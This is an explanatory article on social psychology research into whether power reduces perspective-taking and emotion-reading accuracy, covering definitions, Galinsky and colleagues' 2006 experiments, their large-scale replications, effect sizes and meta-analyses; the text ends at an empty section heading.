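# Power and reduced perspective-taking, empathy and motor resonance

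## What is being measured, and how is power given in a laboratory?

Since at least the 1970s, social psychologists have reported that power makes people attend less to others. The claim now is that someone who holds power, or only feels powerful, is less likely to take other people's viewpoints, reads their emotions less accurately, is less moved by their suffering, and shows a weaker response in the brain's movement areas while watching another person act. In an influential 2006 paper, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues tied power to a reduced tendency to comprehend how other people "see, think, and feel". Larger studies have since put parts of the claim in doubt. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, because "power" and "empathy" each cover several things, and writers often cite a finding about one as if it concerned another.

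### Power, status and socioeconomic status

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, give the usual definition of power as asymmetric control over valued resources in a social relation. One party controls something the other wants or fears, and the other has less control in return. A manager who can put staff on a high-profile project therefore has power only over the staff who want to be on it. The resource can also be unpleasant, such as a punishment or a dull task. Power shrinks when the weaker party can get the same thing elsewhere. Magee and Galinsky deliberately leave influence out of the definition. They treat actual changes in other people's behaviour as a possible consequence of power and a matter for research.

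Status is the respect or admiration that a person receives from others, whereas power depends on what the person controls. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (Farmer, Carr and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of traffic wardens, who have considerable power over anyone parking a car but rather little prestige. The reverse case might be a retired surgeon whom former colleagues admire and consult, but who no longer decides anyone's budget or promotion. Power and status often occur together, since people tend to entrust resources to those they respect.

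Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's standing by income, education and occupation. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for power, but the two can differ. A driver may outrank a parking warden on all three measures, but the warden still decides whether to issue a ticket. Schmid Mast and Hall, in *The Vertical Dimension of Social Signaling*, treat power, status, social class and dominance (a personality trait of seeking control) as forms of one "vertical" dimension, but they warn that behaviour associated with one form may not be associated with another. For example, a preoccupied boss may hardly look at subordinates, while an informal leader whose position depends on the group's goodwill may look at its members a great deal. So a study comparing rich and poor people gives only indirect evidence about power.

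### Four things that "empathy" can mean

The word "empathy" is harder to use precisely than "power". Judith Hall and Rachel Schwartz, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describe an analysis of more than 400 research articles on empathy. Almost half the time, the definition in an article did not fully match what the researchers measured. Four outcomes matter for the research on power.

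**Perspective-taking** is working out what another person sees, knows or thinks. Malbois and Hurst-Majno (2022), in *Empathy is not so perfect!*, a paper about physicians, note that one can do this by imagining oneself in the other's situation or by imagining being that person, with their history and character. Neither method guarantees a correct answer. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, distinguish taking another person's perspective, which means imagining it, from getting it, which means obtaining new information, such as by asking them.

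**Empathic accuracy** is how correctly a person infers another's emotions or thoughts. To measure it, researchers need a right answer to score against, such as what the other person reports having felt, or the emotion that an actor posed for a photograph. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds...* (2024), a paper on whether people who read others well also treat them well, points out that the name suggests that people who read others well also have their interests at heart. That does not follow, because people can also use the skill to swindle others.

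**Empathic concern** is feeling for another person's suffering and wanting it relieved. Malbois and Hurst-Majno follow the psychologist Daniel Batson in holding that it has two preconditions, valuing the other person and perceiving that they are in need. Someone who shows little concern may therefore have missed the need, or may have seen it and not cared. Concern also differs from catching the other's emotion. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* (Depow and Inzlicht, 2025) treats emotion sharing, perspective-taking and compassion as separate components of empathy, and distinguishes all three from personal distress, the self-focused anxiety that other people's troubles can provoke.

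**Motor resonance** is activity in a person's motor system while they watch someone else act. Researchers usually measure it by stimulating the brain and recording the response in a muscle. It involves no judgement about the other person and need not involve any feeling. A related measure, automatic imitation, is based on reaction times. Participants press a key with their index or middle finger, depending on which number appears on a screen, while a hand on the same screen moves one of its fingers. Automatic imitation is how much more slowly they respond when the hand moves the other finger than when it moves the same one.

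Many researchers measure perspective-taking and concern by asking people about themselves. The most common questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, has a separate scale for each. *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* quotes a sample item from the concern scale: "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me." The sample item for perspective-taking is about trying to look at both sides of a question. Among the 220 Norwegians who filled in both scales, the correlation was 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so a person's score on one scale only weakly predicts their score on the other. Both scales measure how people see their own habits, not whether they understand others correctly.

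Suppose a manager has to tell an employee that the company is cutting her job. He has known for a month and she has not. If he takes her perspective, he will remember that the new organisation chart means nothing to her and that she will want to know about her notice period first. He shows empathic accuracy if he recognises her silence as shock rather than mistaking it for calm, and empathic concern if her distress troubles him and he wants to ease it. His motor system may also respond slightly when he sees her hand tighten around a cup, though neither of them would notice this motor resonance.

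He could do very well at the first two and fail at the third if he foresees her questions, sees that she is frightened, and uses the moment to get her to sign a poor settlement. Another manager might feel wretched for her and still get nearly everything wrong, taking her silence for acceptance and continuing to talk about company strategy. Malbois and Hurst-Majno make a similar point about two physicians, one who understands patients well and one who understands them poorly but cares a lot. A test that combines everything into one empathy score could rate the two the same.

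### How researchers vary power

To show that power causes any of these effects, researchers have to give power to people chosen at random and withhold it from the rest. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference between them must come from what the experimenter did. But the experimenter seldom changes only how much power people have.

One long-standing method is to assign roles. In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) had volunteers fill in a leadership questionnaire, which the experimenter pretended to mark. The roles had already been assigned at random. The manager then learned that he or she would direct the others in building something from Lego, evaluate them in private, and decide how to divide a $15 bonus. The builders learned that they would have no say in any of this and could not evaluate the manager in return.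 The building never took place. While waiting for it to begin, everyone did the task that the researchers actually cared about.

Such a role resembles power outside the laboratory, but it can also affect people in other ways. Galinsky and colleagues point out that managers may behave as they think a manager should. Managers also have a session to plan, which takes up attention, while the builders wait. This second problem looks serious for research on viewpoints and emotions, because distraction probably makes people of any rank worse at reading faces. The managers in this procedure had also heard that their answers made them the best suited to the job, which may have given them a little status.

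Galinsky and colleagues devised the **power recall task** to avoid the problems of role and attention. Participants in the high-power group are asked to "recall a particular incident in which you had power over another individual". The instructions define power as controlling someone's ability to get something they wanted, or being in a position to evaluate them. Participants then describe what happened and how they felt, on a sheet with 19 lines. The low-power group writes about an incident in which someone else had such power over them. A neutral group, if included, usually writes about the previous day. All the groups do a similar amount of mental work, and nobody is assigned a role to fulfil.

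The task is quick and cheap, and it became very popular. But random assignment here supports only a conclusion about remembering power, since someone who has just written about supervising a summer intern controls nothing in the laboratory. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, object that the task changes how powerful participants feel but not how much power they have. They add that participants may recall quite different kinds of power, so the "same" treatment varies from person to person. The instructions also mention power openly, so participants may guess what the study is about and act as they suppose powerful people act, which psychologists call a demand effect. Researchers have directly tested how much of the recall task's apparent influence survives these objections.

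Khademi and colleagues prefer to give some participants real control over rewards. They form groups of seven, with one allocator, one observer and five receivers. The allocator distributes lottery tickets among the receivers however they like but cannot keep any. The observer watches and has no say. The allocator and observer get the same fixed payment, and the word "power" does not appear in the instructions. Comparing the two comes close to isolating control over other people's outcomes, which the definition of power requires. But distributing lottery tickets once among strangers involves much less power than running a hospital ward for ten years. If allocators and observers behaved alike, the reason might be that the allocators had too little power for it to matter.

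Other researchers study the power people already have, or feel they have, instead of assigning it. Some use questionnaires on felt power, which ask, for instance, how far people can get others to do what they want. Others compare people of different rank, such as managers and their staff. The advantage of rank is that it is actual power, held over years and with consequences. But neither approach can establish cause without further evidence. If senior managers showed less concern for others, power might have changed them, or less concerned people might have been promoted more often. Senior managers also tend to be older, busier and better paid than their staff, and any of these differences could be responsible. When questionnaires measure both power and concern for others, people who describe themselves flatteringly on one may also do so on the other.

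Each method has its own weaknesses, so some researchers combine several. Agreement across different methods is more convincing than repeated results from one. In the five studies of *When Subjective Experiences Matter*, Weick and Guinote used priming (putting people into a powerful or powerless frame of mind, as the recall task does), measured trait dominance, and studied managers with actual power.

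Another problem is that many studies lack a neutral comparison group. Suppose that people in a high-power group score 5 on a test of perspective-taking and people in a low-power group score 7. Power may have lowered the first score, or powerlessness may equally have raised the second, since people who depend on a boss have good reason to watch the boss closely. Only a neutral group can show which happened. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed the designs of 399 studies and found that 257 (64%) compared high power with low power and had no neutral group. Only 68 included high-power, low-power and neutral groups. Much of the literature can therefore show that power makes a difference, but not whether high or low power causes it.

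### Effect sizes, intervals and replications

Researchers report the size of a difference between two groups as **Cohen's d**, the difference between the group means divided by their standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around the mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants judge the emotions in 30 photographs. A neutral group gets 22 right on average and a high-power group gets 20, and the standard deviation in both is 4. Then

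d = (22 − 20) / 4 = 0.5.

By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium difference, the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the neutral group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the high-power group about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

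Any such figure comes from a limited sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different one. The **95% confidence interval** expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers ran the same study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The width depends mostly on the number of participants. For the invented result of d = 0.5, the approximate intervals are:

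| Participants per group | 95% confidence interval for d |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.13 to 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.37 to 0.63 |

With 20 people per group, the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Such a result does not show that power has no effect. A large study with a narrow interval around zero comes much closer to showing that, because it rules out all but very small effects.

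A **direct replication** repeats a study with the same method and new participants. A **conceptual replication** tests the same idea by another method, for example by assigning boss and subordinate roles where the original study used the recall task, or by playing recorded voices where it used photographs. When a conceptual replication fails, defenders of the original finding can always blame the change of method. A failed direct replication is harder to dismiss this way. But a direct replication can also repeat a flaw in the original study. If the original participants guessed the hypothesis and acted to confirm it, the new participants may well do the same, which would reproduce the result even if power had no effect.

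## Does power make people take others' viewpoints less?

Much of the debate about power and viewpoints goes back to *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, in which Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld reported a questionnaire study and four experiments. One experiment tested empathic accuracy, by asking whether powerful people read emotional expressions less accurately, and the rest dealt with perspective-taking. Other researchers have since repeated two of these experiments, one on a very large scale, and neither result has held up well.

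### What the 2006 studies measured

In the questionnaire study, 32 students rated their own power and their tendency to take other people's perspectives. Those who rated themselves as more powerful tended to report less perspective-taking. A sample of 32 gives only a loose estimate of a correlation. If the sample correlation were −0.40, for instance, its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.66 to −0.06, or from a strong relation to almost none. The study also relied on students' descriptions of their own habits and did not manipulate their power. The result is weak evidence that power reduces perspective-taking.

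Experiment 1 was less direct but became much better known. Participants did the power recall task and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own viewpoint (self-oriented), which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or so that an onlooker could read it. Galinsky and colleagues treated a self-oriented E as a sign that the person had not spontaneously adopted someone else's visual perspective. Eight of 24 people in the high-power group drew a self-oriented E, compared with 4 of 33 in the low-power group.

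The task is meant to show what people do without prompting, since almost anyone could work out what an onlooker sees if asked. But the drawing may have little to do with other people's viewpoints, because someone who draws the E for an onlooker may only be picturing how they themselves will look. It is also uncertain how much people spontaneously adopt others' visual perspectives. The usual evidence comes from a task in which participants count dots in a pictured room, and answer more slowly when a figure in the room can see fewer dots than they can. *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* (2017) did not find the same effect with other tasks. If people seldom take others' perspectives spontaneously, power cannot reduce this by much, and some other habit may explain why 45 of the 57 participants drew an E that others could read.

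Experiments 2a and 2b tested whether people allow for what someone else does not know. The 42 undergraduates in Experiment 2a did the power recall task and two unrelated tasks, then read a story in which they and a colleague ate at a fancy restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend. The dinner went badly, and the colleague e-mailed the friend: "About the restaurant, it was marvelous, just marvelous." Participants knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had not been there and had only the e-mail to go on. Participants rated how the friend would interpret the message, on a scale from sarcastic (low) to sincere (high).

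The high-power group gave an average rating of 3.74 and the low-power group 4.84 (d = 0.77). If one person were picked at random from each group, the low-power person would give the more sincere rating about 71% of the time. The difference in Experiment 2b was similar (d = 0.68). Galinsky and colleagues proposed that people start from their own viewpoint and then adjust for the other person's, and that powerful people adjust too little. In the restaurant story, powerful people would start from knowing that the dinner was bad and not allow enough for the friend's never having heard about it.

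However, the scenario has no correct answer. A friend could suspect sarcasm from the wording alone, so a low rating is not necessarily a mistake. Neither Experiment 1 nor Experiment 2a included a neutral group.

### How firm is the forehead result?

Experiment 1 involved so few people that the calculation is easy to follow. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not. In the high-power group, 8 people drew a self-oriented E and 16 did not. In the low-power group, 4 did and 29 did not. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

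odds ratio = (8 / 16) / (4 / 29) = 0.500 / 0.138 = 3.63.

The odds ratio of 3.63 is imprecise, though it looks strong compared with 1, which would mean no difference. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 13.9, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect of power to a nearly 14-fold increase in the odds.

A p-value gives the probability of a difference at least this large if power had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A standard chi-squared test gives p = 0.052 here, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.10. The table shows how the result would change if a few members of the high-power group had drawn the letter the other way round.

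| High-power participants who draw differently | Self-oriented, high power | Self-oriented, low power | Odds ratio | p (chi-squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual result) | 8 of 24 | 4 of 33 | 3.63 | 0.052 |
| One | 7 of 24 | 4 of 33 | 2.99 | 0.11 |
| Two | 6 of 24 | 4 of 33 | 2.42 | 0.21 |
| Three | 5 of 24 | 4 of 33 | 1.91 | 0.37 |
| Five | 3 of 24 | 4 of 33 | 1.04 | 0.97 |

If five people had drawn the E differently, there would have been no effect. A change by just one person could have raised the p-value from borderline to unremarkable, while one more self-oriented E in the high-power group would have lowered it to 0.02. The result may still be right, but the experiment could not distinguish a large effect from no effect, and finding out would require repeating it with many more people.

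### The sarcastic e-mail with 2,969 people

Experiment 2a got that larger test in *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which ran the same set of studies at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada, and most of them with an online sample too. The project mainly tested whether results depend on when in the semester students take part, but it also served as a large replication of ten findings. The team asked the original authors for materials and advice, and thanked Galinsky and Inesi for their suggestions on the design.

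| | Galinsky and colleagues, Experiment 2a | Ebersole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42 | 2,969 |
| Mean rating, high power | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| Mean rating, low power | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Cohen's d | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval for d | 0.12 to 1.41 | −0.04 to 0.10 |

In the replication, the two groups gave almost identical ratings. If one participant were drawn at random from each group, the low-power participant would give the more sincere rating about 51 times in 100. The two confidence intervals nearly touch but do not overlap.

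The high-power groups had almost the same mean in both studies, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the low-power groups. If North American students ordinarily give ratings of about 3.8, then the high-power participants in 2006 answered typically, and the 20 or so people who had written about being under someone's power were unusual. The comparison is loose because the samples came from different places and years, but it suggests that even the original difference may have come more from powerlessness than from power.

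The power study's results did not differ between sites by more than chance, which is evidence against the idea that the original effect appears only in certain kinds of participants or settings. I², the share of the differences between samples that sampling error cannot account for, was 0.01%. One of the 21 samples showed a significant difference in the predicted direction and none showed one in the opposite direction, which is about what chance would produce if there were no effect. But all the sites used the same materials, and all the participants lived in North America or took the study online from the United States, so the low I² cannot rule out an effect that depends on different materials or a different culture.

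Another worry is that the participants were not paying attention. More than a third of them (37.3%) failed a demanding check on whether they had read the instructions, but Ebersole and colleagues found no sign that the power result depended on passing it. They also found no sign that it depended on essay length (p = 0.53), which they tested because people who wrote more had probably engaged more with the memory. The position of the task in the session made no appreciable difference either. The same participants showed a large Stroop effect (d = 0.88), the slowing that occurs when people name the font colour of a word that spells a different colour. This suggests that most of them were doing at least some of the tasks properly.

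Essay length is a crude measure, since a student can fill a page about supervising a younger sibling without feeling powerful. Galinsky, Rucker and Magee (2016) answered with a short commentary, *Power and Perspective-Taking*, and Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, defended the recall task by arguing that its effects depend on how easily the memory comes to mind. Ebersole and colleagues concluded that the effect is not distinguishable from zero with these samples, settings, materials and procedures, and that their results do not settle the broader theory. This seems right, but the replication is hard to fault as a test of the restaurant scenario, and it leaves room for at most a very small effect.

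### Why 42 people can give so large an estimate

Small samples combined with a preference for positive results can produce the gap between 0.77 and 0.03, even without misconduct or mistakes.

With 21 people in each group, the estimate of d varies a great deal from one sample to the next. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is about 0.31. To reach p < 0.05, a study of this size needs a difference of at least

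d = 2.02 × √(1/21 + 1/21) ≈ 0.62,

where 2.02 is the critical value of the t-test for 42 participants. So any significant result from such a study has to be at least medium-sized, whatever the truth is.

Suppose the true effect were d = 0.2. A study with 21 people per group would then reach significance only about one time in ten, and any significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect at least threefold. If journals publish only the significant studies, readers will see only the overestimates. Even if power had no effect at all, about one study in 40 would give a significant result in the predicted direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, researchers would need nearly 800 participants in total.

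The 2006 paper reported several successful experiments, which would be good evidence against chance if they were a complete record of what the team tried. But small studies often miss real effects. With 21 people per group and a true effect of 0.5, only about a third of studies would reach significance. An unbroken run of successes in small experiments therefore means either that the true effects were large or that some other results or analyses went unreported. The replication makes a large effect very doubtful for the restaurant scenario. There is no direct evidence about unreported results, and it would be difficult to find because few psychologists registered their plans in advance in 2006.

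### Repeating the forehead experiment

There is less evidence on Experiment 1. A conference poster by Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1 Provide Mixed Evidence*, reported one direct replication in person and two conceptual replications online, with American and British participants. The American online sample showed a trend in the predicted direction, but the other two samples did not. Across all three samples, the odds ratio was 0.85 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.33).

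The poster's abstract does not specify which kind of drawing the odds refer to, so the figure can mean either of two things. If it gives the odds of a self-oriented E under high power relative to low power, as in the calculation above, then the powerful participants drew slightly fewer self-oriented letters, against the prediction. If it gives the odds of an E drawn for others, it has to be inverted for comparison with the 2006 result:

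1 / 0.85 = 1.18, with an interval from 1 / 1.33 = 0.75 to 1 / 0.55 = 1.82.

Two of the three samples did not trend in the predicted direction, so the result seems more likely to have been slightly against the prediction, but the abstract does not make this clear.

On either reading, the interval includes 1 and lies well below the original estimate of 3.63. If 12% of people with low power draw a self-oriented E, as in 2006, then even at the top of the more favourable interval about 20% of people with high power would do so, compared with the 33% that Galinsky and colleagues observed. Pooling the old and new results, weighted by precision, gives an odds ratio of 0.98 (interval 0.64 to 1.49) on the unfavourable reading and 1.31 (0.86 to 2.00) on the favourable one. An odds ratio of 1.31 would mean about 15% under high power against 12% under low power.

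These results are weaker evidence than the e-mail replication. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk presented them as a poster, not a full paper, and only one of the three samples repeated the original method. The interval also doesn't rule out a modest effect. Online participants may have nobody in front of them to read the letter, which could weaken any influence of power on how they draw it. But the original experiment was so imprecise that these replications outweigh it by roughly nine to one in the pooled estimate, so it would be odd to keep citing the 2006 figure without them.

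### Does status work the other way?

Research on status also challenges the simple claim that power reduces perspective-taking. Blader, Shirako and Chen (2016) argued in *Looking Out From the Top* that earlier work on rank had focused on power and neglected respect. They predicted that high status would increase perspective-taking, whereas most earlier research had found that high power decreases it. In five studies using several kinds of perspective-taking task, they reported that status and power consistently had different effects.

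Two of the three had already found a similar split for fairness. In the series of studies reported in *Differentiating the Effects of Status and Power* (Blader and Chen, 2012), people who regarded themselves as higher in power treated others less fairly than those who regarded themselves as lower in power. For status the pattern was reversed. If this carries over to viewpoints, the powerful parking warden should be less inclined to take the driver's viewpoint, and the admired retired surgeon more inclined to take her former colleagues'. One plausible reason is that respect depends on what other people think, so those who have it need to keep track of others' views, while a person who controls a budget can keep that control without doing so.

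If status and power have opposite effects, studies that mix them will be hard to interpret. A senior manager usually has both, so a comparison of managers with junior staff could show an effect in either direction, or none. The recall task may have the same problem. Someone who writes about captaining a school team may remember the team's respect as vividly as the right to choose who played, and the effects of the two memories could cancel each other out. This could explain the null result for the e-mail scenario, but the explanation was made after the fact, and the 2006 participants received the same kind of instructions. Ebersole and colleagues made their data public, so if the essays are included, someone could test the explanation by comparing participants who wrote about being respected with those who wrote only about control.

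It is unclear how far to trust the split between status and power. The two papers share two authors, and no independent team seems to have directly replicated the five perspective-taking studies. Recent work on a related outcome points the other way. Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (in press) state their finding in their title, *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status*. Helping people is different from understanding their viewpoint, so the results could all be correct. Still, they make it hard to maintain that power generally makes people antisocial while status makes them considerate.

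### Other tests up to 2026

Few later studies have directly tested the effect of power on perspective-taking, and most of the related ones tested something different. Florida Tech's *Power and Perspective-Taking* summarises a study in which 100 college students wrote about a time when they had either more or less power than their roommates, then described how well they could understand their roommates' point of view. Among students in a position of power, those with higher self-esteem reported understanding more. Power may affect secure and insecure people differently, but people with high self-esteem may also rate themselves more highly on most things, including insight. The study did not check the students' answers against what their roommates thought.

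Work on social class has used a more objective task. PsyPost's *Higher class individuals are worse at reading emotions and assuming the perspectives of others* describes an experiment in which 138 students at New York University moved objects on a screen according to what a virtual figure could see. Unlike the forehead drawing and the e-mail scenario, this task has right and wrong answers. Students of higher social class did worse. But social class is socioeconomic status, not power, so the result bears on power only indirectly. The study is useful to research on power mainly because it offers a better measure.

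*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), the largest recent synthesis, combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants in all. The results supported the theory that power directs people towards rewards and quick, automatic thinking and away from threats and careful thought. Less careful thought might well mean less adjustment for what other people know. But the synthesis does not settle whether power reduces perspective-taking, because that was not among its eight outcomes, which include attention to rewards, mood and disinhibited behaviour. A meta-analysis can also overestimate effects if the small studies it combines exaggerate them and it does not successfully correct for this.

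There are very few direct replications. An online atlas of replications run by FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists only one for *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the failed repeat of Experiment 2a, and omits the forehead poster. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Experiment 2b or of the questionnaire study. The questionnaire study would be cheap to repeat with a thousand people, but it would show only how people see themselves. A useful next study of the e-mail scenario would add a neutral group and give some participants actual control over something that another person in the room wants. The failed replication tested only the effect of remembering power, so holding power could still have an effect.

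## Do powerful people read emotions less accurately?

In Experiment 3 of *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, seventy students looked at photographs of 24 faces and decided whether each showed happiness, sadness, anger or fear. Those who had just written about having power over someone made 4.54 mistakes on average, while a control group made 3.11. Galinsky and colleagues took this as a sign that power impedes empathy.

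The high-power group made 46% more mistakes than the control group, but the difference was only about one and a half faces out of 24. The high-power group got 18.9% of the faces wrong and the control group 13.0%. Both groups were good at the test, since someone choosing at random would get 18 of the 24 faces (75%) wrong.

Lucky guesses hide some of the difference. Suppose that people either recognise an expression or guess among the four emotions. A guess is wrong three times in four, so dividing the mistakes by 0.75 gives the number of faces that people failed to recognise:

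high power: 4.54 / 0.75 = 6.1

control: 3.11 / 0.75 = 4.1

On this simple model, power cost people about two faces in 24. Scores also need adjusting before anyone compares tests with different numbers of options, since 81% is a better result with four options than with two. Hall, Andrzejewski and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of judging others' traits and states*, compared tests using an index called pi, which converts a multiple-choice score into the equivalent score on a two-choice test. If P is the proportion correct and k the number of options,

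pi = P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2)).

The students' scores become 93% and 95%.

The photographs come from a standard test, the Diagnostic Analysis of Nonverbal Accuracy (DANVA-2), which has people match each posed expression with one of four labels. It doesn't test whether they can notice an expression unprompted, recognise a mixed or hidden feeling, or work out what the feeling is about. A manager who tells an employee she is losing her job has no labels to choose from, and the employee may be trying to keep her face still.

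Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2013), in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, call the recognition of facial expressions a very simplistic measure of empathic accuracy. They add that scores on different accuracy tests correlate only weakly, if at all. So even if power reliably made people slightly worse at recognizing facial expressions, that would not show that powerful people are worse at understanding feelings in general.

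Experiment 3 was also small. With 35 people in each group, a difference had to reach about d = 0.48 to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is modest, the published estimate is probably too large. Unlike the first two viewpoint experiments, Experiment 3 did not have anyone write about being powerless, so powerlessness cannot explain the difference.

### The same test with the opposite result

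Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) reported in *Give a person power and he or she will show interpersonal sensitivity* that power made people better at assessing others. They ran four studies, each with a different measure of accuracy.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | High-power or low-power role in an interaction | People in videotaped interactions |
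| 2 | 134 | High-power, low-power or neutral words in a word-completion task | People in videotaped interactions |
| 3 | 96 | Recall of high power or low power, or a control task | Emotional expressions (DANVA-2) |
| 4 | 157 | Instructions to identify with an empathic, egoistic or neutral leadership style | Nonverbal signs of emotion |

Study 3 is the closest to a direct replication of Experiment 3, since both used the recall task and the DANVA-2, but their results pointed in opposite directions. *Nonverbal Communication and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations* (Hall, Latu and colleagues, 2013) reports that in the 2009 studies, people in the neutral condition were closer in accuracy to the low-power group. This suggests that high power raised accuracy, whereas in Experiment 3 it seemed to lower it.

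Chance could account for much of the disagreement. Study 3 had about 32 people per group, so its estimate was at least as imprecise as Experiment 3's. If power has little or no effect on test scores, small studies will find effects in both directions, and journals that prefer clear results may publish a few of each.

The participants' memories may also have differed. Bombari and colleagues point out that nobody controls how people recall the incident. Some may focus on the circumstances, which could prepare them for a task that requires reasoning about other people. Others may focus on how they felt physically, which could help them more with recognizing expressions quickly. This is speculation, but it could explain why the same instructions produce different results.

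Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall found that feeling respected and proud accounted for part of the benefit. So the benefit may have come partly from remembering status rather than power.

Expectations may also influence the results. In two studies by Carney, Hall and Smith LeBeau, described by Hall, Latu and colleagues, undergraduates predicted that people of high rank or dominant personality would pay less attention to others. A student who acted this way after the recall task might hurry through the photographs and make more mistakes. This would explain the result of Experiment 3 but make the result of Study 3 harder to explain.

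Research with recorded voices supports Galinsky and colleagues. People with a strong general sense of power, and people whom researchers had made to feel powerful, recognised emotions from tone of voice less accurately than people low in power. The claim that power impairs emotion reading therefore has support beyond a single experiment with photographs, though there is also contrary evidence from more than one experiment.

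### What more than 90 studies add up to

More than 90 studies have compared how accurately people higher and lower in some kind of hierarchy perceive others. Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu (2015) combined this research in a meta-analysis, *The vertical dimension of social relations and accurate interpersonal perception*. Two of the three had also worked on the 2009 studies, so they had already taken a position. But they included unpublished data, some of it their own, which helps offset journals' tendency to favor positive results.

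They sorted the studies by setting, type of accuracy and type of standing. In the "testing" studies, participants judged prepared material such as photographs or recordings. In the live studies, participants judged someone they had dealt with, and researchers usually took that person's own report as the right answer. Accuracy could mean inferring what someone felt or was like, or recalling what they had said or done. Standing could be socioeconomic status, a dominant personality, actual rank, or a position that an experimenter had assigned or induced.

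| Setting | Kind of accuracy | Kind of standing | Result for people of higher standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Inference | Socioeconomic status | More accurate |
| Testing | Inference | Power varied by experimenters | No clear difference |
| Testing | Inference | Dominant personality | No overall difference |
| Testing | Recall of others' words | Power varied by experimenters | More accurate |
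| Live | Inference | Power varied by experimenters | Less accurate, but the method is doubtful |

The overall effect was tiny. Bombari and colleagues, who saw the meta-analysis before publication, report an average correlation of 0.07 (a d of about 0.14), with powerful people more accurate. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the more powerful group would be more accurate than one from the less powerful group about 54 times in 100. An experiment with 70 participants would detect such an effect less than one time in ten.

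The average effect of 0.07 is tiny, but the individual results varied far more than chance would predict, so power may help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese conclude from this literature, in *Power and Social Information Processing*, that powerholders as such are neither more nor less accurate.

The positive result for recall concerns a different ability from reading emotions. In three studies by Overbeck and Park (2001), participants took high-power or low-power roles in a computer simulation of office e-mail. The low-power participants depended on decisions made by the high-power participants. In the first two studies, the high-power participants were better at telling apart the individuals they dealt with. In the third, this advantage weakened when their task focused their responsibility on the organisation instead of on people.

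A manager can remember who asked for a later deadline without knowing how worried that person was. Schmid Mast and colleagues suggest that powerful people may store such details because they could be useful later. However, powerful people don't always have better recall. Hall, Latu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barreto, Ellemers and Fiske in which people with low power were better at remembering who had made a sexist remark in an online discussion.

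Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu found that people with empathic, responsible dominant personalities tended to be more accurate, while those with egoistic, aggressive ones tended to be less accurate. Schmid Mast and colleagues add that the second relation was not statistically significant. In an experiment (Study 4 of the 2009 paper), participants who adopted an empathic leadership style also read emotions better than those who adopted an egoistic one. But personality questionnaires measure a wish to control others, which people can have without any power.

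In studies of actual workplaces, however, the relation between power and accuracy is mostly positive, according to *Interpersonal accuracy in relation to the workplace, leadership, and hierarchy* (Schmid Mast and Latu, 2016). These studies are weak evidence about the effects of power, because people who read others well may get promoted more. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite evidence that extraverts who recognise emotions accurately are more likely to emerge as leaders, and that accuracy is associated with better political skills, which are associated with higher salaries. A company could therefore have perceptive senior managers even if every promotion made them slightly less perceptive.

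Experiments avoid this problem. Bombari and colleagues list 14 experimental results on power and accuracy, leaving aside the two on viewpoints. They count the men and women in one study separately. Sorted by setting, the results look like this:

| Setting | Power improved accuracy | Power reduced accuracy | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging material on a computer | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Judging a partner face to face | 2 | 3 | 4 |
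| Total | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Counting results this way is crude because it ignores the size of each study. The classification is also debatable, since one of the five positive results comes from Kunstman and Maner's *Sexual overperception*, whose title suggests bias rather than accuracy. All three positive results in the computer row come from the 2009 paper, and the one negative result there is Experiment 3. The other three negative results come from face-to-face studies, which have a different problem.

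### Is the subordinate a good reader, or the boss easy to read?

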